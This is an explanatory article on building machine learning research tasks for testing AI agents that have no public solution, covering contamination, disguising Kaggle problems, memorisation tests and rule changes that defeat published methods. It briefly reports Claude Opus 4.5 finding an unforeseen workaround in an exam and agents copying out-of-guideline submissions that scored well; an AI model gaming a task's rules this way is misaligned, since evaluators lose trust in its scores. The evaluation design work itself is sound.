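# Designing machine learning research tasks that have no public solution

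## What an ML research task is, and what makes it novel

A machine learning research task is a test in which an AI system has to improve a machine learning program by experiment, for instance by making a model train faster or reach a lower error. Companies and outside evaluators use such tasks to estimate how much of AI research an AI system could do without people. The system being tested is an agent, which is a language model that uses tools in a loop to write code, run it, read the result and try again. Many of these tasks come from past competitions and published papers whose solutions are on the web. A language model may have read those solutions in training, so a high score could reflect memory as easily as research ability. Evaluators therefore want tasks with no public solution.

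### The parts of a task

Every task has an instruction, a starting state, a budget of time and compute, and a scorer (the program or procedure that turns the agent's submission into a number). *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) has seven tasks that each run on one graphics card. Its language-modelling task shows how small a complete task can be.

The instruction is to train a better model of TinyShakespeare, a text of about a million characters, by predicting each next character. The agent begins with a working script, the starting solution, which trains a small four-layer network and reaches 3.438 bits per byte. This is the average number of binary digits the model needs to encode a character, so lower is better. Uniform random guessing among the text's 65 different characters would score about 6.0. The agent has 40 minutes on one Nvidia A100. It may enlarge the network, lengthen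 the context or change the optimiser, but it has no internet access and may not use a pretrained model. The data loading and the scorer are in a separate script that the agent may not edit. When time is up, the builders' software runs an original copy of that script outside the agent's workspace. The task would have the same parts if it allowed eight hours and used a larger text.

Kampa and colleagues report improvement relative to the starting solution, so a model at 2.063 bits per byte would count as 40% better. That percentage doesn't show how much a good researcher could have improved the solution. Many builders therefore add a reference solution, which is strong and hidden from the agent. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five conference papers from 2025, kept each paper's data, evaluation scripts and weaker comparison methods, and removed its proposed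 method. The comparison methods mark the bottom of the scale, and the removed method marks a soft upper limit. To check the package, they put the method back and reproduced the published scores with small deviations. A human baseline, the recorded attempt of a qualified person under the agent's conditions, can also help readers interpret a score.

*AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from published papers. The benchmark supplies no baseline code, but the top of its scale is the best public result, so a published method already achieves the top score.

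### Why a public answer spoils the measurement

Contamination is the presence of a task, its answer or a close variant in a model's training data, or in material that the agent can look up during the test. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts both verbatim copies of test items in the training data and syntactic contamination, where the training data contain a superficial rewording of a test item, with other synonyms or punctuation. Researchers disagree about whether rewording should count, because recall and reasoning are hard to tell apart once the words differ. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a set of 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, instead defines contamination by its effect, as inflated performance that does not carry over to new problems.

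Much of research consists of finding out what to try, and a public answer removes that part of the task, leaving only the implementation. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) gives some idea of how much that part matters. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on eight H100 graphics cards in the shortest time. In each of 19 tasks, the agent received one record-holding script and had to match the speed of the next record. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speed-up on average. Agents based on OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% with a pseudocode description of the next record's change, and about 46% with every form of hint together. A model that remembers the contest's change log already has such a hint.

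Agents based on DeepSeek-R1 did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because they wrote faulty code when they attempted the harder changes. An answer is therefore useful only to a system that can implement it, but this limit matters less now. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that their agents did all the engineering of two research projects without human help but failed on the research itself. Agents like these can implement an idea they remember, and the idea supplies what they lack.

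The effect of having seen a test during training is easier to measure on question benchmarks than on research tasks. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The version whose training included three repetitions of six benchmarks scored 53.27% on average, while the version trained on a similar amount of clean data scored 42.47%. For research tasks, these figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size, because the answer to a research task is a method that the model must still turn into working code.

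An agent with web access can look up answers it did not learn in training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, sort what such an agent may find into three grades: pages that merely identify the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain the answer. In one of the older medical question sets they studied, the agent could retrieve answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. On the biology and chemistry part of a harder, newer set, leakage raised scores by up to 4%. Cutting off internet access, as Kampa and colleagues did, prevents this kind of leakage but not leakage through training data.

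### Three strengths of novelty

Builders call a task novel for very different reasons. The weakest is that no copy of the answer is public. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) includes a task instruction that could support this claim. The task is again the NanoGPT speedrun, but it runs on A100 GPUs, and the score counts the run time of the whole script and rewards a final loss below 3.28, with each 0.001 of loss worth roughly 20 seconds. The contest's records were set on different hardware and under different scoring rules, but anyone who knows them knows most of what is worth trying.

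A stronger claim is that no close relative of the problem is public. Suppose that builders label the rows of a table with a function they wrote themselves, then ask the agent to predict the labels of further rows. No public dataset contains that function. How close a relative must be to do harm is partly an empirical question, which Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied for coding and reasoning questions in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They define a semantic duplicate as a training example that looks different from the test item but whose solution is enough to solve it. In the training data of Olmo 3, a language model with open data, they found such duplicates for 76% of the items in one programming benchmark and for every item in another. When they trained models on artificial duplicates at about the natural rate, 4 in 10,000, scores on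 a set of reasoning puzzles rose by 10 to 11 percentage points.

Texts that only shared a topic with the puzzles had almost no effect. The thousands of public documents about training language models therefore don't spoil a task on that subject unless one of them supplies the solution. However, training on duplicates of half the puzzles raised scores on the other half just as much, by around 20 points, so a builder who publishes half of a family of tasks may have given away the rest. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) treats this as a separate level of contamination, in which training and test items come from the same distribution.

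The strongest claim to novelty is that no published method works on the task without real adaptation. The table with the invented labels may not meet this standard, since an ordinary decision-tree package might fit the labels at the first attempt. The central question of an unpublished paper is a better candidate. Kirgis and colleagues took two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not made public, and gave an agent each paper's question, six days, $3,000 of model credits and access to the open web. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions, and rejected both. The agents had read widely available work and could run it, but this was not enough. Their poor judgement of time and evidence also contributed to the failure.

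Even here the novelty is limited. The agents' proposed directions closely mirrored the authors' own, and the reviewers noted that the agents built mainly on earlier research. One of the two questions concerned TabPFN, a published model. Research always uses published knowledge, so "no published method works" can only mean that published methods are still far from a solution.

A task that is made completely novel stops being research, because the unknown part of a research task has to be something the agent can discover with the data and budget it has. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) planted arbitrary private conventions in their tasks, such as dividing by 235 where 240 would be as reasonable. Their strongest agent passed 68% of trials when given a short document that listed the conventions, and none without it. Nothing the agent had read or memorised beforehand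 could have supplied the conventions, and no experiment could have revealed them. Tian and colleagues say that success on these tasks measures whether the agent holds and applies a key.

### METR's criteria

METR, an organisation that measures potentially dangerous capabilities of AI agents, wrote a guide for outsiders who wanted to contribute to its task suite. METR stopped taking submissions in November 2024, but the guide remains a convenient standard. According to its *Desiderata* page, which describes what makes a good task, the solution should not have been published, should be unlikely to be published later, and should not be especially similar to anything in the training corpus. The task should also stay robust against later models that may have memorised public solutions in more detail.

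The condition about the future is easy to overlook. A task built on the NanoGPT speedrun meets it poorly. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 3 and published every record, so next month's record may be the improvement the agent is supposed to find. Tasks built on unpublished papers have the same weakness to a lesser degree. One of the two papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues became public soon after the experiments, so its question can no longer be used as a task without a public solution. METR also warns that a task can become easier without being leaked if someone releases a software library that does the job in a single call.

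METR gives writing a Python interpreter as an example of a task that is too close to the training corpus, because the source code of existing interpreters is public. METR would rather ask for an interpreter for a new and eccentric language. That task has no public solution, but the textbook way of building interpreters still applies, so METR's conditions don't require a new method. The conditions are also in tension with METR's separate preference for natural tasks.

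METR tells contributors not to post task details on the web, to keep files private (a link that anyone can open is not private), and to avoid AI assistants whose makers may train on the conversation. If an agent needs documentation, METR suggests providing a local copy instead of live internet access.

A quicker check is to ask a current model about the task and see whether it produces the answer. METR calls this good to have but says it does not remove the concern. Chan and colleagues, for example, concluded that contamination had little effect on their results, but said they could make no guarantees about future models. They found no relation between GPT-4o's familiarity with a competition's web pages and its performance there, and rewriting the descriptions to hide their origin hardly changed its results. In early experiments, however, the GPT-4 base model was given the first few rows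 of a famous Kaggle dataset and produced several more from memory.

A later model differs from the one that passed the check in its capacity to memorise and in its training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that larger models can memorise more text word for word, and that new benchmarks spread quickly into forums, code repositories and derived datasets. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which searches web-scale text collections for exact matches, found newer benchmarks gradually appearing in recent collections. The growth is uneven, as a single web crawl from January 2025 held fewer benchmark items than an older, larger and more selective collection. A builder cannot predict which collection the next model will train on.

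The check can also miss knowledge the model already has. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that memorisation tests usually match strings, so they are unlikely to detect a model that has learnt the same problem in other words. A model may also know an answer without being able to use it. Zhao and colleagues observed that their agents failed to reproduce speedrun records which the underlying models might well have seen in training. A stronger successor that had seen the same records could succeed. A record of where the task's files have been and who has seen them is better evidence of novelty than one model's failure to recite them.

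### Routes to novelty

Builders can combine several routes. Obfuscation hides a problem's origin but keeps its substance, as in the competition descriptions that Chan and colleagues rewrote. The A100 speedrun changes the objective. Builders can also invent data. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes tasks built from scratch with only 50 to 200 samples each, though for training agents rather than testing them. Procedural generation uses a program to produce many tasks from a few parameters, and according to *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a system called DiscoGen does this for algorithm discovery. *FrontierCS 2*, like *ResearchGym*, works from existing code. It removes a working part and keeps that part as the reference solution.

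| Route | What it changes | What it leaves recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising a known problem | Names, wording and setting | The substance; the known solution still works |
| Changing the objective or adding a constraint | What earns a good score, or which solutions the rules allow | The data, the code and most published techniques |
| Building a dataset with a hidden rule | The function that produces the labels | The form of the problem, such as classifying rows of a table |
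| Generating many tasks from parameters | The particular instance | The family to which all instances belong |
| Writing a new codebase | The code and its internal conventions | The standard algorithms inside it |
| Adapting a published codebase | The part that the builders remove or alter | The rest of the code, and the paper behind it |
| Using work not yet published | Public access to the answer, until publication | The earlier research on which the authors built |

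## Disguising a known problem

A past Kaggle competition comes with data, a working scorer and a leaderboard of human results. Obfuscation lets a builder keep most of this while hiding the problem's source. This approach assumes that a model that cannot identify the source cannot use what it remembers about the problem, which is safer to assume for remembered answers than for remembered methods.

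### The procedure on one example

One of the 75 competitions in MLE-bench is titled *ventilator-pressure-prediction*. Each row of its table describes one moment of one breath from a mechanical ventilator. The columns give the breath's number (`breath_id`), the time (`time_step`), two properties of the lung (`R` and `C`) and two control settings (`u_in` and `u_out`). The agent has to predict the air pressure.

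The builder first removes names and provenance: the title, host, dates, prizes, citations and links. The agent's prompts need the same edits. MLE-bench's standard instructions tell the agent that it is taking part in an offline version of Kaggle competitions. AIDE, the scaffold (the program that runs a language model as an agent) in many of the benchmark's experiments, also mentioned Kaggle, so Chan and colleagues added an option to obfuscate those references. Some licences require attribution, including those of the 35 Kaggle competitions used in *ML2B* (Trofimova, Shamina and colleagues, 2025). Anyone who disguises and shares such data has to keep the credit in a file that the agent cannot open. After these changes, the ventilator task has no title, but its description still mentions ventilators and lungs.

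The next step is to rewrite the task description. Chan and colleagues show one description before and after rewriting, from a competition about magnetic interactions between atoms. The original explains nuclear magnetic resonance, names the research group and its universities, and lists five cash prizes. The rewritten version states the quantity to predict, then gives only the metric, the submission format and the list of files. This removes phrases that a model might associate with the competition's web page. A similar rewrite of the ventilator task would describe it as predicting one column with the lowest mean absolute error. The column names would be the remaining clue, because few other tables contain `breath_id`, `u_in` and `u_out` together.

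The third step is to rename columns, files, category values and row identifiers. Chan and colleagues did not do this in the example they print. The target is still `scalar_coupling_constant`, one file is still `mulliken_charges.csv`, and the sample submission still begins with row 2324604. In the ventilator table, `breath_id` could become `group` and the other columns `x1` to `x6`. Someone could still recognize the source, because the renamed file would have the same number of training rows as the public copy, about 6 million, and begin with the same values.

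The builder can then transform or resample the data. Shuffling the breaths and dropping some at random hides the row count and the familiar first rows. Small changes to digits hide exact values, and rescaling each column to a mean of zero hides its units. These changes preserve the shape of the label distribution, the correlations between columns, and the pattern of missing values. The ventilator data would still be short sequences with two constant columns and a target that depends on the history of a control signal. A model whose training data covered the competition well could guess the source from this structure.

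Some properties of a dataset are hard to hide without changing the problem. *AgentGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) describes two Kaggle competitions with such properties. In one, 51% of the rows in a random holdout had an exact duplicate among the training rows. In the other, the test period began on the day the training period ended. Renaming the columns hides neither property. Adding noise would break the exact duplicates, but the original contestants could exploit those, so their leaderboard would no longer be a fair comparison. A builder who transforms data should therefore check that a known good solution scores about the same on the original and transformed versions.

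### Testing whether a model recognises the source

The last step is to test whether the disguise works. The direct test is to give a model the same instruction and files as the agent, let it compute statistics, and ask it several times to name the public source. The test needs two controls. The undisguised version shows whether the model can name the source at all, and a problem that was never public shows how often the model makes a confident wrong guess. Repeating the test after each disguising step also shows which clue revealed the source. Chan and colleagues report no such check on their rewritten descriptions.

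MLE-bench measured GPT-4o's familiarity with each competition as the average probability that its base model gave to each successive token (a word or part of a word) in the original competition page and the five most popular discussion posts. This indicates whether a model has read about a competition, but not whether it would recognise the competition in disguise.

For tables, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, devised four tests of memorisation:

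- The header test shows a model the first rows of a file and asks for the next ones.
- The row completion test does the same from a random position.
- The feature completion test hides one highly distinctive value in a row and asks for it.
- The first token test asks only for the beginning of the next row and compares the model's accuracy with that of always guessing the commonest value.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed the header test on all six of the older public datasets. For four of them, other tests showed that the models had also memorised rows from the rest of the file. None of the tests detected memorisation of five datasets that were newer or harder to obtain.

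If a model recites a table's exact values, that is close to proof that it has memorised them, because nobody can repeatedly guess the exact values of random measurements. A negative result means little, since the prompt may fail to draw out a table the model has memorised. These tests are most useful before the builder disguises the problem, when a memorised table can still be rejected. They also work after renaming, which leaves the values intact. Once the builder has altered the values, a model that recognised the table might recite the original numbers, which would not match, and the test would miss the memorisation.

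A model can also learn a dataset's statistics without memorising its rows. GPT-3.5 showed no sign of having memorised random rows of the California Housing data, but when Bordt and colleagues gave it only the dataset's name and column names, it generated new rows whose correlations matched those of the real data. Such a model might recognise a table from its statistics even after every individual value has changed. Builders should also search transcripts of the agent's runs for the source's name, because an agent may recognise a dataset only after plotting it.

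### Why a lower score needs a control

A score may fall after disguise because the model can no longer rely on memory, or because the disguise removed information that any solver would use. Bordt and colleagues separated the two effects by disguising familiar and unfamiliar datasets in the same way. They gave each model 20 labelled rows and asked it to predict the label of another row without writing code. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on the well-known Titanic passenger data and on ACS Income, a newer census dataset that it showed no sign of having memorised.

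| Version of the data | Titanic | ACS Income |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the source named | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Irrelevant digits changed and identifiers defaced, source still named | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Columns and categories reworded, source no longer named | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Anonymous columns with rescaled numbers | 0.65 | 0.57 |

The small changes in the second row lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 14 points on Titanic but did not lower it on ACS Income. The changes were irrelevant to the prediction, so those points had probably come from remembered passengers. The prompt still named the source, so removing the name is not the most important part of a disguise. Anonymous columns lowered accuracy on both tables. They also stopped the model from using general knowledge about age, work and income, which would help even a model that had never seen the census data.

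An agent that trains its own predictor depends less on column names, because a decision-tree program does not use them. The names still help the agent decide which combinations of columns to compute, so a builder who uses all the disguising steps makes the task somewhat harder even for an agent with no memory of the original problem. The builder can measure this added difficulty only by applying the same disguise to a new problem.

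### The MLE-bench experiment of 2024

Chan and colleagues tried obfuscation on their whole benchmark by rewriting all 75 competition descriptions by hand. They ran GPT-4o in AIDE with 10 seeds, or ten separate attempts at each competition. GPT-4o did well enough for a Kaggle medal in 8.5 ± 0.6% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4 ± 1.0% with the rewritten ones (± one standard error).

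These errors limit how small an effect the experiment could detect. If the two sets of runs were independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 1.0²), or about 1.2 percentage points. An observed gap would have to exceed 2.3 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 3.3 points, nearly two-fifths of GPT-4o's original score. GPT-4o won about six medals per run of the 75 competitions. If one of those six had depended on recognising the competition, the experiment would have missed the effect about four times out of five.

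A more sensitive experiment would take a lot of compute. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap would take about 160 runs of each version. One run of the whole benchmark can use 1,800 GPU-hours.

The disguise was also light. If the printed example is typical, both versions kept the original column and file names, so a model that had seen a competition in training could have recognised it in either version. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o did not depend on the wording of the descriptions, but much weaker evidence that it did not depend on memory of the competitions.

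GPT-4o was also too weak at engineering for memory to make much difference. In the main experiments with AIDE, it produced a valid submission in only 55% of attempts and won no medals in 11 of the 19 competition categories. Hiding a task's source cannot lower a score that is already zero. Later systems score high enough for a much larger drop. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports medals in 43.56% of MLE-bench competitions. Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*, a third-party tracker rather than the official leaderboard, lists 77.78% for a system that combines four models. Better engineering could explain all of this progress. But larger models tend to memorise more, and this holds for tables too, according to a companion to the paper by Bordt and colleagues with the same main title, *Elephants Never Forget* (2024). A null result for GPT-4o therefore cannot rule out a memory effect in models that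 remember more and can use what they remember.

Later work has not settled the question. In the closest thing to a repetition, Trofimova and colleagues compared short, structured descriptions with an obfuscated format on ten competitions that their benchmark shares with MLE-bench. The structured descriptions gave better results on five competitions and led to a working solution in all three runs of each, while the obfuscated format had failures on five. Trofimova and colleagues conclude that clear descriptions help models understand a task without letting them take shortcuts from memory. The comparison doesn't rule out such shortcuts, because a clearer description could also help a model recognise the problem. It does suggest that a clumsy disguise can lower scores by itself.

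*KompeteAI* (2025) found that several agents won medals at a higher rate on MLE-bench than on the real Kaggle leaderboards. Memorization is one possible reason, but the difference may also arise because MLE-bench usually scores agents on a new test set made from the public training data, since Kaggle often keeps the original test labels private. Tan and colleagues tested a 2026 model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 16 public Kaggle competitions. They warn that the model may have seen full solutions in training and say they have not measured how this affects their comparisons.

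### When the model remembers the method

Even a perfect disguise leaves the winning method useful. Trofimova and colleagues print a script that GPT-4.1-mini wrote for the ventilator data. For each breath, the script computes earlier values of `u_in` and its running total, then trains LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. An agent could do the same with a column called `x5` without knowing that the data came from a ventilator, as long as it knew that ordered measurements with a control signal call for this treatment. Plagiarism checks don't solve the problem either. Chan and colleagues compared submissions with up to 50 public notebooks per competition and found no copying, but they acknowledge that the reuse of high-level strategies is difficult to detect.

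In Spiesberger and colleagues' terms, the original competition is a semantic duplicate of its disguised version, and the same is true of reworded mathematics problems. Disguising a problem therefore supports only the weakest claim to novelty, and only if the model does not recognise the source.

A disguise that only stops the agent from reciting labels or copying a finished script may be enough for some purposes. If an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can build a good predictor from an unfamiliar table, knowing that decision trees and running totals often work is part of the skill. Human engineers also remember what won past competitions, and employers value them for it. But an agent with this knowledge can't be tested on whether it could have discovered those methods itself.

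Some knowledge falls between general methods and memorised answers, which makes it difficult to classify. A contestant who has read the discussion forum may know that half of a competition's rows have duplicates, or that its test period follows its training period. This knowledge helps with the disguised copy and almost nothing else, so it counts as contamination under Chan and colleagues' definition. An evaluator can test for its effect by giving the agent fresh problems of the same type. Ten of the competitions that Trofimova and colleagues collected could serve this purpose, because they came from university courses and small organisations and had no public code or forum discussion. If an agent does well on disguised famous competitions but poorly on equally hard obscure ones, it is probably relying on knowledge of particular datasets.

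## Changing the objective or adding a constraint

The method that works best on a known problem still works best when the problem is disguised. To make that method fail, a builder has to change the problem itself. The builder can keep most of the data and code but change what earns a good score or what the agent may do. This creates a new problem only if the change affects the part of the solution that people have published.

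### Which knowledge a change makes useless

A newer track of the NanoGPT speedrun counts training steps instead of training time. Contestants may change only the optimiser (the rule that updates the network's weights), its schedules and a few related settings. Faster GPU code no longer helps, and a slower optimiser is worthwhile if it needs fewer steps.

Much of the old knowledge still applied after the metric changed. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents, based on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, that worked on the new track for two weeks. One of them read the scripts from the older contest and listed tricks to try, including a momentum schedule and larger weight decay. The best run needed 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the human baseline, and built on publicly posted optimiser variants. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty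 check, neither agent improved on the baseline.

A cap on size can change which published methods are useful. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reviews a contest in which a language model and its training code had to fit into 16 MB together, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100s. 16 MB holds about 8 million weights at two bytes each, or about 32 million at half a byte each, so methods for storing weights in fewer bits become central. Published advice on choosing a model's size from the compute budget is little help. But the compression methods are also public, and contestants used versions of a known one, GPTQ. Some of the strongest results came from careful tuning of existing components. Others introduced new ideas, such as a tokenizer that handles capital letters separately.

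A builder must also be able to enforce the new rules. A program can check a file's size, but other rules need judgement. OpenAI found that when a submission outside the contest's guidelines scored unusually well, other contestants' agents sometimes copied the idea.

The task generator DiscoGen also offers a score based on energy. Such a score, or a cap on energy use, can make the fastest known settings a poor choice. A graphics card that draws 700 watts for 6 minutes uses 70 watt-hours, while one limited to 300 watts for 10 minutes uses 50. The published speed record would lose, but an agent could fix that simply by lowering the card's power limit. The constraint is interesting only if it also changes which model or training method is best.

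Banning an operation can exclude a whole family of solutions. For example, forbidding backpropagation, the standard way to compute how each weight affects the error, rules out almost every public training script. But researchers have published methods that work without it, such as evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move the weights in the direction that helps. A ban is therefore more effective if nobody has had a reason to work under it before.

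A ban can also block a shortcut that another change to the task leaves open. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked language models for code that draws familiar objects upside down or on their side. They prohibited functions such as `rotate` because a model could otherwise write its usual drawing code and add one line to turn the drawing.

Invented languages make existing code useless, but textbook designs can still apply, as in METR's example of writing an interpreter for a new language. To make those designs less useful too, the task builder has to change how programs run as well as their syntax. In Befunge-98, an existing language that differs in both ways, a program is a two-dimensional grid and execution can move through it in any direction, so a parser that reads line by line doesn't work. An equivalent ML task might require the agent to write a training program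 in an invented array language with unusual rules for combining arrays. The agent could not copy existing PyTorch code but would still know how gradient descent works.

If a task uses an invented game, the agent can't rely on what people have already learned about that game. Another METR task is to build an AI player for Cowthello, a new board game. Opening books and trained evaluation networks for existing games don't transfer directly to a new one. Tree search and learning from self-play do. Tree search, for example, needs only a program that lists the legal moves and recognises a win. A task like this tests whether the agent can adapt general methods to new rules within its budget, but it is weaker evidence of whether the agent could have invented those methods.

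METR would ideally avoid artificial restrictions that a real agent would not face (discussed in a later section), but some constraints have an obvious practical purpose. In one of METR's examples, the task changes from training a 10-billion-parameter model from scratch to adapting a pretrained one to run on consumer hardware.

### Testing whether the change matters

The builder can test an altered task by running the best published method for the original problem on it, at first changing only the parts of the method that the new rules forbid. If the method still beats every alternative, the change to the task is cosmetic, and an agent that remembers the method needs no new idea. The alternatives should include at least one method that the builder designed for the new rules, since beating a weak starting solution proves little.

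If the old method loses, the builder should tune it before concluding that it no longer works. Any competent agent would try several learning rates, so if that is enough to make the old method win, the task mainly tests tuning. The builder should also run public methods from neighbouring fields. Under a size cap, for example, the usual training recipe may fail while a published compression method still scores best.

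In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes a change that failed this sort of test. He had designed a take-home exam for engineers who make code run fast on AI chips. Candidates optimised a program for a simulated chip, and by late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 could match the best human result within the two-hour limit. Hume then chose another optimisation problem, rearranging data on a simulated chip without causing memory delays.

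Opus 4.5 found a workaround that Hume had not considered. He patched the exam to exclude it, and the model then seemed unable to find the most efficient solution, but it solved the patched version when given a longer thinking budget. The simulated machine was new, but Hume concluded that engineers on many platforms had struggled with the same kind of problem, so the model had plenty of training data on the necessary tricks.

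Hume's next version used puzzles with a tiny, heavily restricted instruction set and scored solutions on how few instructions they used. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tested it on. After he wrote more puzzles, colleagues confirmed that people could still outperform the model. These results cover only one model, and Hume wrote that he was curious how long the exam would last.

Trying a strong model is an easy supplement to the builder's test, because the model will attempt many of the published methods from its training data. Its failure does not prove that those methods fail, as it may have stopped too early. If Hume had relied on the shorter attempt, he would have kept a problem that Opus 4.5 could solve.

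### A constraint that reverses a ranking

Suppose a builder starts with an ordinary language-modelling task, where the agent has plenty of text but limited compute. The best-known method is an autoregressive model, which predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead hides random tokens in a passage and learns to restore them from the context on both sides. Earlier research found that, when trained on each token only once, diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss.

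The builder now limits the agent to 100 million tokens of text but provides enough compute to train on it hundreds of times. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on similarly small datasets. The table gives their validation losses for 100 million tokens (lower is better).

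| Rule | Autoregressive | Diffusion | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the text, with the model size recommended for it | 7.07 | 10.65 | Autoregressive, by 3.58 |
| As many passes as help, with the best model size | 3.71, after 50 passes | 3.55, after 500 passes | Diffusion, by 0.16 |

With too many passes, the autoregressive models overfitted, getting better at the training text and worse at new text. The diffusion models had different tokens to restore on each pass and showed no sign of overfitting. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same crossover at a larger scale, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 10 billion distinct tokens of Python code.

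The reversal depends on the exact limits on data and compute. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that the compute diffusion needs to catch up grows as the number of distinct tokens to the power 2.174, so doubling the distinct text multiplies the necessary compute by about 4.5. A builder who doubled the dataset without enlarging the compute budget could make the old method the better one again.

A small adaptation may also be enough to make the old method work. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained 0.6-billion-parameter models for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. The plain autoregressive model averaged 46.83% on six benchmarks, and the diffusion model averaged 48.08%. With 10% dropout (randomly switching off part of the network during training) in its feed-forward layers, the autoregressive model averaged 51.30%. Increasing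 its weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.1 to 0.5 also put it ahead of the diffusion model, at 49.95%.

These results partly conflict with the other two. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that neither hiding input tokens nor applying dropout to the attention weights closed the gap. Ni and colleagues also report that adding noise helped autoregressive models, but not enough for them to catch up. But Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1, which Gao and colleagues found too weak to prevent overfitting. The experiments differed in data, model size and measures of success, so they do not establish which method is better in general. An unmodified autoregressive script may lose under the new rule while a version with one extra line wins, which matters to the builder because adding that line is some adaptation but hardly a new method.

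Both answers have been public since 2025. An agent given this task today may remember the diffusion result, the dropout result or both, so a task builder would need a reversal that nobody has reported.

Poor tuning can also produce a false reversal. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that an optimiser called Soap overtook Muon, the usual starting point in the step-count speedrun, when models with 130 million and 520 million parameters trained on eight times the standard amount of text for their size. It also warns that the order of optimisers can flip arbitrarily without rigorous tuning, and that ranking them by their losses early in training sometimes gives the reverse of the final order. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) recommends comparing methods over a grid of model sizes and amounts of text per parameter. A builder with less money should at least tune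 both methods separately and let both runs finish under the limits that the agent will have.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Wu and colleagues changed a rule in each of 11 familiar tasks to study whether language models can apply a skill outside its usual setting. They called the altered versions counterfactual tasks, and tried to keep the reasoning as difficult as in the originals. One used ThonPy, an invented version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. In Python, position 1 of the list `[3, 5, 8]` holds 5, but in ThonPy it holds 3. In other tasks, models had to add in base 9, or judge whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places.

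GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude model and PaLM-2 generally did worse under the altered rules. Their scores mostly stayed above chance, but arithmetic accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so this pattern suggests that familiarity mattered more than closeness to the ordinary rule. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap with base 10 but did not close it for bases 9, 11 and 16.

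The models also had some transferable skill, since those that did better on an ordinary task usually did better on its altered version. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and recall can coexist. They tested models from 2023, so their results are weak evidence of how large the effect is now.

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) report a much larger drop for newer models. They wrote 80 programming problems and asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to solve them in five obscure languages, with the language's documentation in the prompt. The strongest models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. The best result in any obscure language was 11.2% (9 of 80 problems), which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 when it could run its programs and correct them up to five times.

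Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with an earlier experiment on Pyth, a language derived from Python, where examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Much of a model's Python knowledge will therefore probably carry over to a language invented by renaming Python's keywords.

### Unfamiliar rules or missing ability

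An agent may score low under new rules because it ignored them, misunderstood them, understood them but applied them slowly and made mistakes, or lacked the ability that the task was supposed to measure. Sharma and Chopra's Python results rule out the last explanation for the algorithms themselves, because the best models could solve all 80 problems in a familiar language.

Scarce training data only partly explains the drop. Sharma and Chopra counted 2,028 public code repositories tagged with Brainfuck and only 86 with Befunge-98, yet the best score was 6.2% in Brainfuck and 11.2% in Befunge-98. Some languages are more awkward to write. Brainfuck has eight commands that move along a strip of memory cells and change them one at a time, so even simple programs are laborious for people. The models also had no way to build tools. An agent with several hours and a Python installation could write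 a translator that turns ordinary code into Brainfuck, so the models' low scores are a poor guide to how such an agent would do.

Wu and colleagues used a rule-comprehension check to test whether a model had understood the altered rule. The check is a much easier question under the same rule, chosen so that the old and new rules give different answers. For base 9, they asked for the number after a given one. The number after 8 is 9 in base 10 but 10 in base 9, so a model that ignored the instruction would answer 9. For ThonPy, they used very simple programs, such as those that look up one item in a list.

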